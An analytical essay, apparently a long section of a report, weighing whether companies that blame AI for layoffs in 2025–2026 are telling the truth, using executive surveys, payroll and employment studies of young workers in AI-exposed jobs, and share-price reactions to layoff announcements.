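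The ratio of thirty compares different kinds of cuts. A company that plans to drop ten posts next year because it expects AI to improve counts toward the 60 percent, but a company that has already replaced ten clerks with software doesn't count toward the 2 percent, which covers only large cuts. The ratio would fall, probably by a lot, if it included small replacement cuts and left out anticipatory cuts that companies had only planned.

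The 90 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the central banks' results. In the New York region, only 15 percent of service firms using AI said it had led them to hire less. In the four countries Yotzov and colleagues studied, 26 percent of firms expected AI to reduce their employment at all over the next three years. Different samples could explain part of the gap, since senior executives who answer a long survey about the value of AI probably work at companies that have invested in it.

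The institute also used a broad definition of AI. Forty percent of the executives said the most valuable kind to them was rule-based automation, which companies have used for decades, and only 9 percent said generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven't Realized Yet* notes that Scaled Agile sponsors the institute. Scaled Agile promotes its own method for building AI into a company's work, so it benefits from a report that finds companies acting too early and recommends training and better measurement.

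The true share of companies making cuts in anticipation of AI is therefore probably well below 60 percent. But other surveys support the main finding, that executives expect much more from AI than they have seen.

| Survey | Effect reported | Effect expected |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues, US firms | 0.09% fewer staff over three years | 1.2% fewer over the next three |
| Baslandze and colleagues, US economy | About zero in 2025 | 0.4% fewer staff in 2026 |
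| New York Fed, service firms using AI, 2025 | 1% had laid off staff in six months | 13% expected to |
| McKinsey, 2026 | 14% had cut staff in the past year | 39% expected to in the next |

Executives have overestimated AI's effect on headcount before. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32 percent of respondents to its 2025 survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. A year later, 14 percent reported a reduction, yet even more expected one the following year. The New York firms may have made the same mistake. Fortune (2025) reported that 13 percent of the service companies using AI expected layoffs in the following months, but the 2026 survey found that only 4 percent had made any. The two figures cover different half-years, so some of the expected layoffs could have happened in between.

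These forecasts matter for Kratsios's claim because executives gave them to a central bank in confidence, with no reporters or shareholders to impress. If a finance chief who told the bank that AI would shrink the company's staff also gives that expectation as the reason for a layoff, the reason is probably sincere, even if the forecast is poor.

Finance chiefs' private expectations were also larger than the public claims that followed. The 0.4 percent fall they expected in 2026 comes to about 502,000 jobs, more than three times the cuts that Challenger attributed to AI through November. The two figures measure different things, because the forecast includes vacancies that companies leave unfilled and the many small firms that never announce anything. The forecast is also very imprecise, with a margin of error from 78,000 to 925,000 jobs. Still, if companies were exaggerating AI's role on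 a large scale, one might expect their public claims to exceed their private expectations.

British firms that expected AI to lower their employment told the Bank of England that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. In a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, more American chief executives expected AI to lead to hiring than to firing, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). KPMG's chief executive, Tim Walsh, said most companies could not yet see a return on the AI they were using, but 90 percent of the Return on AI Institute's respondents reported at least moderate value from it.

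Some employers that cut staff because of AI have since rehired. In research by Careerminds, which sells services to companies making layoffs, nearly a third of employers had rehired for between a quarter and half of the roles they had cut, and another 35.6 percent had rehired for more than half. HCAMag reported that the AI tools had needed more human help than employers expected. As at Commonwealth Bank, the rehiring fits cuts made in anticipation of what AI could do better than it fits cuts made to correct over-hiring, since a company has little reason to want surplus staff back.

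### Managers who admit to stressing AI

Resume.org, a commercial website that helps people write résumés, surveyed 1,000 American hiring managers in December 2025. It asked whether they had chosen AI as an explanation because it sounded good, which none of the surveys above asked executives. It announced the results in a January 6 press release, *The Great Turnover* (2026).

NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, reported that 59 percent of survey respondents emphasise AI when they explain layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than citing financial constraints. Kratsios used nearly the same phrase seven months later, with "in the press" in place of "with stakeholders". He may have seen the survey or one of the many articles about it, in which case his remark and the survey result are not independent evidence.

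A manager who agrees with Resume.org's sentence seems to accept that money was the real reason, that the company stressed AI instead, and that it did so to please stakeholders. But someone whose company had both a tight budget and a useful chatbot might agree because the company talks about the chatbot more. Summaries of the survey also differ. In NJBIA's version, managers "emphasize" AI, which could mean choosing the more attractive of two true reasons. Conffab's *The Great Turnover* (2026) says companies frame layoffs as driven by AI, which sounds more like inventing a reason.

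Of the same managers, only 9 percent said that AI had fully replaced certain roles, 45 percent said it had partly reduced the need for new hires, and 45 percent said it had had little or no impact on staffing, according to HRTech Edge. If all 1,000 managers answered both questions, at least 4 percent must have stressed AI while seeing little or no effect from it, because the 59 percent who stressed AI and the 45 percent who saw little or no effect add up to 104 percent. The overlap could also be as high as 45 percent, so the published percentages don't establish whether AI washing is rare or very common.

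The managers also gave their main reasons for the layoffs they expected in 2026. AI and reorganisation each accounted for 17 percent of answers, and budget constraints for 15 percent. If more than half of companies were using AI to disguise money trouble, more managers would probably have named budgets when asked privately. The 17 percent for AI is also not far below the 21 percent of announced cuts that employers publicly attributed to it between January and November 2026. Companies therefore don't appear to name AI far more often in public than in private, though the comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of managers' answers and the second is a share of jobs.

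Résumé websites publish surveys like this one for publicity, and a finding that most companies mislead people about layoffs is more newsworthy than a finding that few do. Resume.org also gains customers when people worry about their jobs. Kara Dennison, its head of career advising, told reporters that AI had become an explanation for layoffs "because it sounds strategic and forward-looking". Her explanation is plausible, but her employer wanted publicity for the result.

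If Resume.org found its respondents through a paid online panel, as such sites often do, people falsely claiming to be hiring managers could have distorted the results. Suppose that only 10 percent of real hiring managers stress AI in this way, but half of the respondents are impostors who answer yes or no at random. The result would then be 30 percent. Real hiring managers at a large company may also know little about how it explains layoffs, because they fill vacancies in their own departments while executives and communications staff decide what to say.

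### Kratsios's two claims

Resume.org's survey is the only one of these that directly supports Kratsios's claim about motive, and the support is weak. Even if the survey were badly wrong and the true share were 20 percent instead of 59, it would still be fair to say that "many" companies stress AI because it sounds better. The managers were talking about stakeholders, though, who include investors, customers and staff as well as the press.

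The surveys support Kratsios's claim about the causes of layoffs less than the headlines of August 2026 implied. According to the central banks' surveys, companies uncommonly laid people off because AI had replaced them, so it is doubtful that AI was already doing the work of most people whose layoffs were attributed to it. But the same executives expected AI to reduce their staff, and some laid people off because of that expectation. Without it, those layoffs would not have happened, or not as soon. None of the surveys measured how many of the layoffs publicly attributed to AI were of this kind. The New York Fed could get an approximate figure by adapting its existing question about hiring to ask firms that have blamed AI for a layoff how many of those workers they would have kept without it.

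## What employment data show

Economists can use payroll records and household surveys to look for AI's effect on jobs without relying on companies' explanations for layoffs. If AI is eliminating work, employment should fall faster or grow more slowly in occupations whose tasks AI can do than in occupations whose tasks it can't.

### Comparing exposed and less exposed jobs

The first step is to score each occupation's AI exposure, meaning how many of its tasks AI could do or speed up. Many studies use scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, based on a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. Roughly, a task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to save that much time. If eight of an occupation's 20 tasks count fully and six count half, it scores 11 out of 20, or 0.55.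 Software developers and customer service workers score high, while cleaners score low. The scores don't measure whether employers use AI for those tasks.

Economists then compare how employment changed in more and less exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They use the less exposed occupations to estimate what would have happened in the more exposed ones without AI. This applies the counterfactual test to occupations instead of companies.

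The best-known comparison comes from three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, who updated their results in August. They used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and compared the top two groups with the bottom three. For workers aged 22 to 25, with employment in November 2022 set at 100, the results were:

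| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More exposed | 100 | 89 |
| Less exposed | 100 | 110 |

If the more exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, employment in them would have reached 110 instead of 89. The shortfall is 21 out of 110, or 19 percent. The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave 15 percent.

Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the occupations more exposed to AI grew by about 10 percent, much the same as in the less exposed ones. A general slump in demand for programmers' or accountants' work should have hurt these older workers too. But companies often protect experienced staff in a downturn by cutting recruitment first, so the difference between age groups doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause.

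Stronger evidence comes from how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its chatbot Claude hand over a task entirely or work on it with the chatbot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where users mainly handed tasks over. A one-standard-deviation increase in this kind of use was associated with a fall of about 10 percent in their employment, while collaborative use was not associated with a fall. There is no obvious reason why high interest rates or the end of the pandemic boom would reduce young workers' employment most in occupations where users hand tasks over to a chatbot.

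The less exposed group is an imperfect comparison, though, because AI may affect it too. Suppose AI eliminates a programming job, and the graduate who would have taken it becomes an electrician's apprentice instead. Employment falls by one in the more exposed group and rises by one in the less exposed group, so the gap grows by two jobs even though AI eliminated only one.

### Why the totals barely move

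The same payroll records show no widespread job losses. Total employment in the ADP sample rose about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose about 4 percent. Torsten Slok also used ADP figures when he wrote that there was "zero evidence" of AI-related job losses, but he was looking at totals, where a problem confined to people in their early twenties is hard to see.

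The Yale Budget Lab, which Martha Gimbel directs, has tracked the whole labour market since 2025 using the government's monthly household survey, including how quickly the mix of occupations changes. If AI were destroying some kinds of office work, the mix should shift unusually fast as people moved into other jobs or out of work. The lab's first report, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before companies widely used AI. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reports that the researchers, who included Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, also found no increase in the share of unemployed people who came from occupations highly exposed to AI.

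Later editions reached much the same conclusion. Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* reported that, by early 2026, people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed for longer. Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It* reported that the Yale researchers, using data up to March, found no statistically significant fall in employment in the most exposed sectors. *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (Kelly, 2026) compared AI's effect so far with that of the internet in its early days. That comparison offers limited reassurance, because the internet eventually eliminated a great deal of work in travel agencies, newspapers and record shops. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* notes that occupations changed somewhat more sharply in the months after AI's launch than after the launch of earlier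 technologies.

The Yale and Stanford results are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them had jobs more exposed to AI in November 2022, so this group was at most about 5.7 percent of the sample. A gap of 21 jobs for every 100 of these workers is at most about 1.2 percent of jobs in the sample, spread over three and a half years. A national survey could easily miss an effect that small, especially since it includes few 23-year-olds in any one occupation.

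### Rival explanations for the young workers' gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how much employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth. Many other things changed at about the same time as AI spread. To test whether some of them explained the fall, the researchers repeated the calculation while allowing for other differences between the occupations.

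| Difference allowed for | Relative fall in employment |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8% |
| Remote work | 15.2% |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1% |
| All three | 8.0% |

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages companies from hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure, so higher rates should have narrowed the gap between more and less exposed occupations. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) had already argued in February that rates were a poor explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Its measure of sensitivity relies on data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the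 rise in rates affected software companies. The paper's argument from timing is better, because the gap kept widening while rates levelled off and then fell.

The end of the pandemic hiring boom explains part of the longer history. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. By November 2022 the fall had roughly cancelled the earlier rise, and the other 17 points came later. Over-hiring may well explain why a company such as Block had surplus staff, but on these figures it doesn't explain why young people's employment in exposed jobs kept falling in relative terms for more than three years after 2022. A slower trend might explain it, since Frank and colleagues, whose work the Stanford economists cite, found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating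 before ChatGPT.

A tax change also made programmers more expensive. From 2022, American companies had to spread their deductions for research, including software development, over several years instead of taking them at once. But the Stanford economists found similar results when they left out technology firms or computer occupations, so a tax on software development can't be the main cause of the gap. Congress also restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, but the gap kept growing.

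The researchers did not test trade policy as a rival explanation, but its timing and likely targets are evidence against it. Trump's large tariff increases began in 2025, and the shortfall had already reached 15 percent by July of that year. Tariffs also most directly affect companies that make or import goods, whose factory and warehouse workers have little exposure to AI. Uncertainty about trade might have discouraged office hiring since then and contributed to the shortfall's rise from 15 to 19 percent.

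Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation. New employees learn partly by sitting near experienced ones, so a company whose staff work from home may find juniors harder to train and hire fewer of them. Many jobs that people can do from home are also highly exposed to AI, which makes the two causes hard to separate. University of Warwick's *Remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* describes a study that favours the remote-work explanation. Co-author Yannick Schindler said that AI may still matter for junior hiring but "wasn't the main culprit" in the slowdown after the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the study's method as closely as they could with ADP's records and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. The disagreement is unresolved and may come from the difference in data, since Schindler's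 study used job postings and online professional profiles.

Rodgers and Kassens, economists writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, blame the business cycle. Since 2022, American companies have hired and dismissed fewer people, which mainly hurts those who don't yet have a job. They argue that exposed occupations are particularly vulnerable because more of them require a degree, so more of their workers enter the job market at 22 or later. The Stanford economists reply that the gap is similar in jobs that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21.

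Education is the hardest objection to answer. Allowing for the share of workers with degrees halves the estimated effect, and allowing for all three differences at once leaves an estimate too imprecise to rule out zero. If graduates who studied during the pandemic learned less, employers might be avoiding them for reasons unrelated to AI. But chatbots are best at the kind of knowledge that textbooks and lectures teach, so a high share of graduates may be part of what makes an occupation vulnerable to them. In that case, allowing for education removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure. They treat the estimates with and without the education adjustment, roughly 9 and 18 percent, as a range.

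The effect may also be smaller outside ADP's customers, because the payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the true gap could be zero. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mainly in education, health care and public administration, and changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference. The gap therefore looks real for young people in the white-collar industries where companies talk most about AI, but its national size is very uncertain.

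Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, wrote that they could not yet say definitively whether AI caused the gap. It probably explains some of it, but how much is unknown. Interest rates, tax and the pandemic boom fit the timing badly, and none of the other explanations readily accounts for why the losses are concentrated in jobs whose tasks people hand over to chatbots.

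### Hires that companies never made

Employment in an occupation can fall because more people leave or because fewer people join. In the ADP data, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others. The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. It appeared quickly in this age group because workers spend at most four years in the group before turning 26, so the group shrinks without steady hiring.

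Kratsios's claim is about layoffs, but AI can reduce employment without them. Suppose an accounting firm has 200 junior employees, 50 of whom quit each year. It used to replace all 50, but once AI can prepare routine tax returns, it hires only 30 a year. After two years it has 160 juniors and has dismissed none of them. The firm then loses a large client, lays off 20 consultants who advised that client, and tells reporters that AI was the reason. Kratsios would be right that the firm wrongly blamed AI for the layoffs, but AI would still have eliminated 40 junior jobs.

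The 40 people who would have held those jobs don't know it. The firm had no reason to announce anything or file a layoff notice, so the missing jobs would not be reflected in Challenger's count or New York's checkbox data.

The ADP results don't rule out layoffs caused by AI, because the departure rate combines resignations with dismissals. People resign less when other jobs are scarce, and a sharp fall in resignations could lower the total even while layoffs rose. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues looked at layoffs more directly, using claims for unemployment insurance in California. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, that study found suggestive evidence that AI-exposed workers with degrees were losing their jobs at higher rates. California has many technology companies, so AI layoffs are likely to appear there first, but companies there also over-hired most heavily during the pandemic.

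### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, published the largest recent estimate of hires never made. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers had not been laid off but were "not being hired in the first place."

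The shortfall is more than ten times the 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. If AI caused only a tenth of the shortfall, that would be about 150,000 jobs. AI could therefore have reduced white-collar employment by more than those cuts did, even if every company that blamed AI for them was lying.

But the estimate doesn't show that AI caused even a tenth. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The fall began in April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies had changed how they worked because of it. AI is a more plausible cause of the losses in 2025 and 2026 than of the first ones. The report's subtitle on the Burning Glass Institute's website begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", which is a stronger claim than the researchers'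 caveats justify.

Estimates of missing jobs also depend heavily on the trend chosen. In 2022, when total employment was more than five million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend, *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic* argued that the figure was inflated because job growth before the pandemic had benefited from falling unemployment, which couldn't continue indefinitely. The white-collar estimate is less open to this criticism because its trend starts in 2005 and includes a deep recession. Still, the gap is only 4.5 percent of the expected total. It would disappear if white-collar job growth without AI would have been about two-thirds of a percentage point a year below the trend after 2019.

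The report also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. This matches the Stanford result for young workers, although postings are a weaker measure than payrolls because companies sometimes advertise jobs they don't intend to fill.

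RAISE US has a reason to emphasise AI's effect on jobs. Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded it to help people find new careers in an automated economy, and it has more than $500 million to spend. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its partners. Those partners have mixed interests, since companies that sell AI benefit when people believe it is powerful but not when people believe it leaves graduates unemployed.

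White-collar hiring may now be recovering. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, about 70,000 of them in professional and business services, according to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026). *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that job openings that month reached their highest rate since May 2024, led by finance and professional services, although the rates of hiring and layoffs barely moved. One month of gains can't close a gap of 1.5 million, and professional and business services include cleaners and security guards as well as consultants. But if the recovery lasts while AI continues to improve, it will suggest that interest rates and other temporary causes explained much of the shortfall.

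### Employment at companies that use AI

Occupation scores don't show whether a particular company uses AI, so other researchers compare companies that have adopted it with companies that haven't. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) examined large American companies from 2016 to 2025. They extracted every paragraph about AI from the companies' annual reports to regulators and had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, score each company's use of AI from 1 to 5. These reports, like Oracle's filing, expose companies to legal risk if they are misleading, so they are a better guide than press releases to whether a company uses AI.

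In 2025, 11 percent of the companies had built AI deeply into their business, and another 10 percent were using it in production and expected it to save or earn money. Two-thirds of the companies in these two groups were in the technology sector. Most of the others had added AI to particular products or processes, or were still exploring it. No insurer was in the first group and fewer than one in ten were in the second, so few insurers had much experience of running on AI when Allstate cited it for job cuts a year later. This makes it more plausible that Allstate cut jobs in anticipation of what AI would do than that AI had already replaced workers on a large scale. However, 61 percent of insurers used AI for a specific purpose, which could include answering claims.

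Yu and colleagues found no sign that companies using more AI had fewer employees. Outside technology, average headcount was about the same at every level of AI use. Among technology companies, the heaviest AI users had a much higher average headcount than the others. The economists concluded that the data did "not yet show large-scale contraction". They suggested that companies might be hiring for new AI jobs while cutting others, or that larger layoffs might come later.

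This is weak evidence against AI layoffs, because the study compares the size of different companies more than it follows changes within each one. Big technology companies adopt AI earlier because they have the data, computers and specialists it requires. The economists also counted Amazon as a technology company. Amazon has more than 1.5 million employees, most of them in warehouses, and would raise the average size of any group it belonged to. A company could cut its staff by a fifth because of AI and still be larger than most companies that had never used it. The data also end in 2025, before Block's layoff and the large monthly totals of 2026.

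The paper also shows how companies' explanations can spread into research. It says companies cited AI-related restructuring as the main reason for almost all of a set of layoffs in early 2026, including 16,000 at Amazon, but Amazon had blamed bureaucracy for its cuts.

The consulting firm PwC found that headcount was growing faster at companies that use AI heavily than at the least exposed ones, according to Fortune (2026). This may be because growing companies have more money to spend on AI, an objection that also applies to Kevin Hassett's similar claim. Fortune also reported that the entry-level share of these new jobs appears to be shrinking, so a company's total headcount could rise while its youngest applicants fared worse.

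A Harvard working paper comes closer to measuring what happens after a company adopts AI. It tracked 62 million workers and found that hiring of junior staff fell by nearly 8 percent within six quarters at companies that had adopted the technology. *The Missing Rung*, by ar1123, attributes the fall to a freeze on new positions, not to layoffs. This agrees with the payroll data and doesn't support companies that say AI forced them to dismiss large numbers of people. But the results describe the average adopter and may not apply to the companies that announced large AI layoffs, which are unusual.

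Comparisons of this kind can also miss layoffs that companies make because they expect to use AI later or need money to invest in it. A bank that dismisses 500 people because it expects to automate their work next year appears in the data as a company that doesn't use AI, so its layoffs make adopters look better by comparison. Layoffs at a company that doesn't use AI but loses customers to an AI product have the same effect. A study could therefore find that adoption leads to no layoffs even though AI was causing them at both adopters and non-adopters.

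### From averages to a single layoff

Yale's finding of stable employment doesn't rule out AI washing, but it doesn't show that companies are inventing their explanations either, as Briefly's headline suggested. The cuts credited to AI in 2026 amount to about 0.1 percent of American workers, so Yale's measures would look almost the same even if every explanation were true.

AI can also replace workers at some companies even when its average effect on employment is near zero. Suppose ten insurers each employ 100 claims clerks. Three of them automate the simplest claims and lay off 40 clerks each. The other seven use AI to offer cheaper policies, win more customers and hire 120 clerks in total. An economist would correctly report that AI had no overall effect on the number of claims clerks employed, even though the first three insurers could truthfully blame AI for their layoffs.

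A clear effect of AI on an occupation wouldn't prove that any particular company was honest about its layoffs either. Even if AI caused the entire 19 percent shortfall among exposed young workers, a software company that cut 1,000 experienced engineers after losing a contract could still be using AI as an excuse.

Payroll records could help test a company's claim that AI caused its layoffs, but ADP removes firms' names from the data it gives the Stanford economists, so they can't match its records to the companies that have publicly blamed AI. A match would show which kinds of workers each company dismissed. The company's explanation would be more believable if most of them did tasks that AI can do. If it dismissed receptionists, salespeople and maintenance workers at the same rate as programmers, replacement by AI would be an unlikely explanation, though the company might still have cut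 jobs to pay for AI.

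## Whether blaming AI pleases investors, the press and the public

Kratsios thought companies blame AI for layoffs because it "plays better in the press", and Diamandis added that their share prices can rise when they do. Whether they are right depends on how reporters, shareholders and the public react to the reason a company gives. Payroll records might show whether AI caused a particular layoff, but not why the company blamed it.

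If companies had drawn bad reactions for months by blaming AI for layoffs, most executives would have noticed, and a desire to please would be a less plausible motive. Bad reactions wouldn't disprove that motive, though, since executives can misjudge an audience.

The most direct statement of the motive comes from a discussion of how to talk about possible job cuts, which Fortune (2026) described in January. One person said, "I'd rather focus on AI than falling demand," because the company would at least look ahead of the curve. This is only one unnamed speaker, but they were stating their own preference, whereas Kratsios was guessing at other people's. Unlike Kratsios, the speaker also said which explanation AI would replace.

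### Why a struggling company might copy a successful one

Investors can see that a company is cutting jobs, but they usually can't see why. Its future profits should be higher if AI lets it do the same work with fewer people, and lower if it is losing customers. A company that is losing customers therefore benefits if investors think it is cutting jobs because of AI.

Suppose that a cut backed by real gains from AI makes a company worth 10 percent more, and a cut caused by weak demand makes it worth 5 percent less. Of the companies that credit AI, 30 percent are telling the truth and the rest are hiding weak demand. Investors know these proportions but not which companies are which, so they value them all at the average:

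0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × (−5%) = −0.5%

When a company with weak demand blames AI for layoffs, its shares fall 0.5 percent. They would have fallen 5 percent if it had admitted the truth, so the excuse saves it 4.5 percentage points. Companies that blame AI truthfully are worse off, because their shares also fall 0.5 percent when they should have risen 10 percent.

A fall in share prices after AI layoffs therefore doesn't refute Kratsios. A rise doesn't prove him right either, since investors may just like the savings. A useful test would compare how share prices respond to otherwise identical layoffs when the company blames AI and when it gives another reason.

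The excuse loses value as more companies use it dishonestly:

| Share of companies crediting AI that are truthful | Change in share price | Gain from blaming AI instead of weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.5% | 7.5 points |
| 30% | −0.5% | 4.5 points |
| 10% | −3.5% | 1.5 points |
| 0% | −5% | None |

If blaming AI also lost a company 2 points by upsetting customers or staff, the excuse would stop being worth using once the share of truthful companies fell to 10 percent. AI washing could then become unprofitable without a regulator stepping in. Honest companies could also set themselves apart by publishing details that are hard to fake, such as how many customer questions a named tool answers.

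The gain from blaming AI also depends on what other explanation the company could have given. A company that admits to over-hiring may be embarrassed, but it is also telling investors that it can manage without the people it is dismissing. If investors marked down such a company's shares by less than 0.5 percent, its managers would do better to admit over-hiring than to blame AI. Blaming AI is most useful to companies whose real problem is falling sales.

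### What happened to share prices

Block's shares rose 24 percent on the day in February 2026 when it announced that it was cutting about 40 percent of its staff, according to ManageEngine (2026), a company that sells software to IT departments. ManageEngine says that shares in Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, also rose after the company cut 700 jobs and told employees that it had to become "AI-native". Neither company was in financial distress, so ManageEngine treats the emphasis on AI as a choice.

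A 24 percent rise in a day is far too large to be ordinary market movement. But Block announced the cuts together with good quarterly results, and the savings alone could have been worth a great deal. If a company worth $40 billion dismisses 4,000 people who each cost it $250,000 a year, it saves $1 billion a year before tax. If investors value that saving at ten times its annual amount, the company's value rises by 25 percent, whatever reason it gave for the cuts.

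To welcome layoffs, investors would have to believe that the company could still do its work without the people it cut. An AI explanation might persuade them, but so might an admission that the company had hired too many people. Block's shares might also have jumped if Jack Dorsey had sent the same letter and results but given over-hiring as the main reason, so the jump is weak evidence that mentioning AI helped.

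CNBC followed 23 companies that had linked layoffs to AI, all of them in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Market Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading* (2026) reported that by May 15, 2026, 13 of them, or 56 percent, were trading below their price on the day they announced the cuts. Those 13 had fallen by about 25 percent on average. Nike was down 35 percent since January and Salesforce 32 percent since the previous September.

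The 25 percent average leaves out the ten companies whose shares had not fallen. If those ten had risen by an average of 10 percent, the whole group would have lost about 10 percent, and if they had risen by 33 percent, it would have roughly broken even. The 56 percent figure isn't striking, because if each share were as likely to rise as to fall, at least 13 of the 23 would fall about one time in three. But American shares in general were reaching record highs that spring, so the group probably did worse than the market.

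The long period makes the cause hard to identify. Salesforce's results, its competitors and the economy could all have affected its share price over those eight months. Market Briefs mentions tariffs and higher costs from the Iran war as other pressures on these companies. Nike had attributed its cut of nearly 800 distribution workers to "automation", which may not have meant AI as most readers understand it.

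One would also expect later falls if the excuse had worked at first. In the invented example, every company that attributes its layoffs to AI starts at −0.5 percent. As sales figures come out over the following months, the 30 percent that were truthful recover and the other 70 percent fall towards −5 percent. Most of the group would then trade below the announcement price because investors had overvalued them on the day. An executive who sold shares before the fall might still benefit from the excuse.

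Shares could also fall at a company that is telling the truth about AI. Daniel Keum, who teaches management at Columbia Business School, told CNBC that if every company uses AI to cut costs, the gain cancels out. An insurer that processes claims at half the cost will have to lower its premiums once its rivals can do the same, which will benefit its customers but may not benefit its shareholders.

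Goldman Sachs analysts came closer to the right comparison because they sorted layoffs by the reason companies gave. Fortune (2025) reported in December that shares had long tended to rise after layoffs presented as strategic restructuring and to fall after layoffs blamed on declining sales and rising costs. That pattern would give a company with poor sales a good reason to explain its layoffs some other way.

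But Goldman found that the pattern had recently changed. Most of the increase in layoff announcements came from companies that cited what Goldman called "benign factors", such as restructuring driven by automation and new technology. Their shares fell an average of 2 percent, and those of companies that cited restructuring fell further. The analysts inferred that investors saw the layoffs as bad news despite the explanations.

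Goldman's finding is evidence against the idea that citing technology raises a company's share price, but not against the idea that it limits the fall. With the values in the invented example, a fall of 2 percent would mean that investors believed roughly one in five such companies, and the excuse would still reduce the fall for a company with weak demand by 3 points. Goldman's category also mixes AI with older automation. And companies that blame poor sales usually do have poor sales, so their shares might fall further because of the sales and not the explanation.

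In October 2025, Andy Jassy replaced the AI explanation for Amazon's 14,000 job cuts after two days. Because only the explanation changed, this could have been a cleaner test of how investors respond to blaming AI. But Jassy was talking to investors about Amazon's quarterly results at the time, and those results matter much more to its share price than a remark about the layoffs.

### Abnormal returns and simulated traders

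Academic researchers remove some of this confusion by calculating an abnormal return, the change in a share price beyond what the whole market's movement would predict. If a share normally moves in line with the market and rises 3 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, its abnormal return is 2 percent. They add up these daily figures over a short period after an announcement, before much other news arrives.

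Chen's undergraduate thesis, *Impact of AI Adoption Announcements on Stock Returns in the Chinese Market* (2026), applied this method to 104 announcements by Chinese companies between February and August 2025. It left out any announcement within seven days of a company's financial results, a rule that would have excluded a case like Block's. Share prices rose an average of 4.4 percent more than expected from the day of the announcement to five trading days later. After 20 trading days the gain was 2.3 percent, too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

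A few companies with large gains pulled up the short-term average, since half the companies gained 0.5 percent or less. The result after 20 days depends on the method used to predict a share's normal movement. A simpler method gave a statistically significant gain of 4.1 percent.

These companies were announcing AI adoption, not layoffs, so the thesis supports only the first step in Diamandis's reasoning, that investors may briefly reward a company for associating itself with AI. A layoff gives investors additional information, and Chinese investors in 2025 may have been more enthusiastic about AI than American investors were a year later.

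*Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) is the only one of these studies to present the same layoff in two different ways, and it used simulated traders instead of real investors. The traders, run by three families of language models, read either a factual version of a layoff announcement or one with an explanation. Each family made 150 decisions on each version.

| Model family | Bought, factual version | Bought, with explanation | Sold, factual version | Sold, with explanation |
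|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 21 | 112 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen | 5 | 9 | 67 | 51 |
| Llama | 7 | 4 | 20 | 19 |

For the same layoff, the explanation made Mistral's traders five times as likely to buy, but the changes in the other two model families were so small that they could be due to chance. Human investors may not behave like any of these models. Comparing an explanation with no explanation also can't show whether AI is a better excuse than over-hiring.

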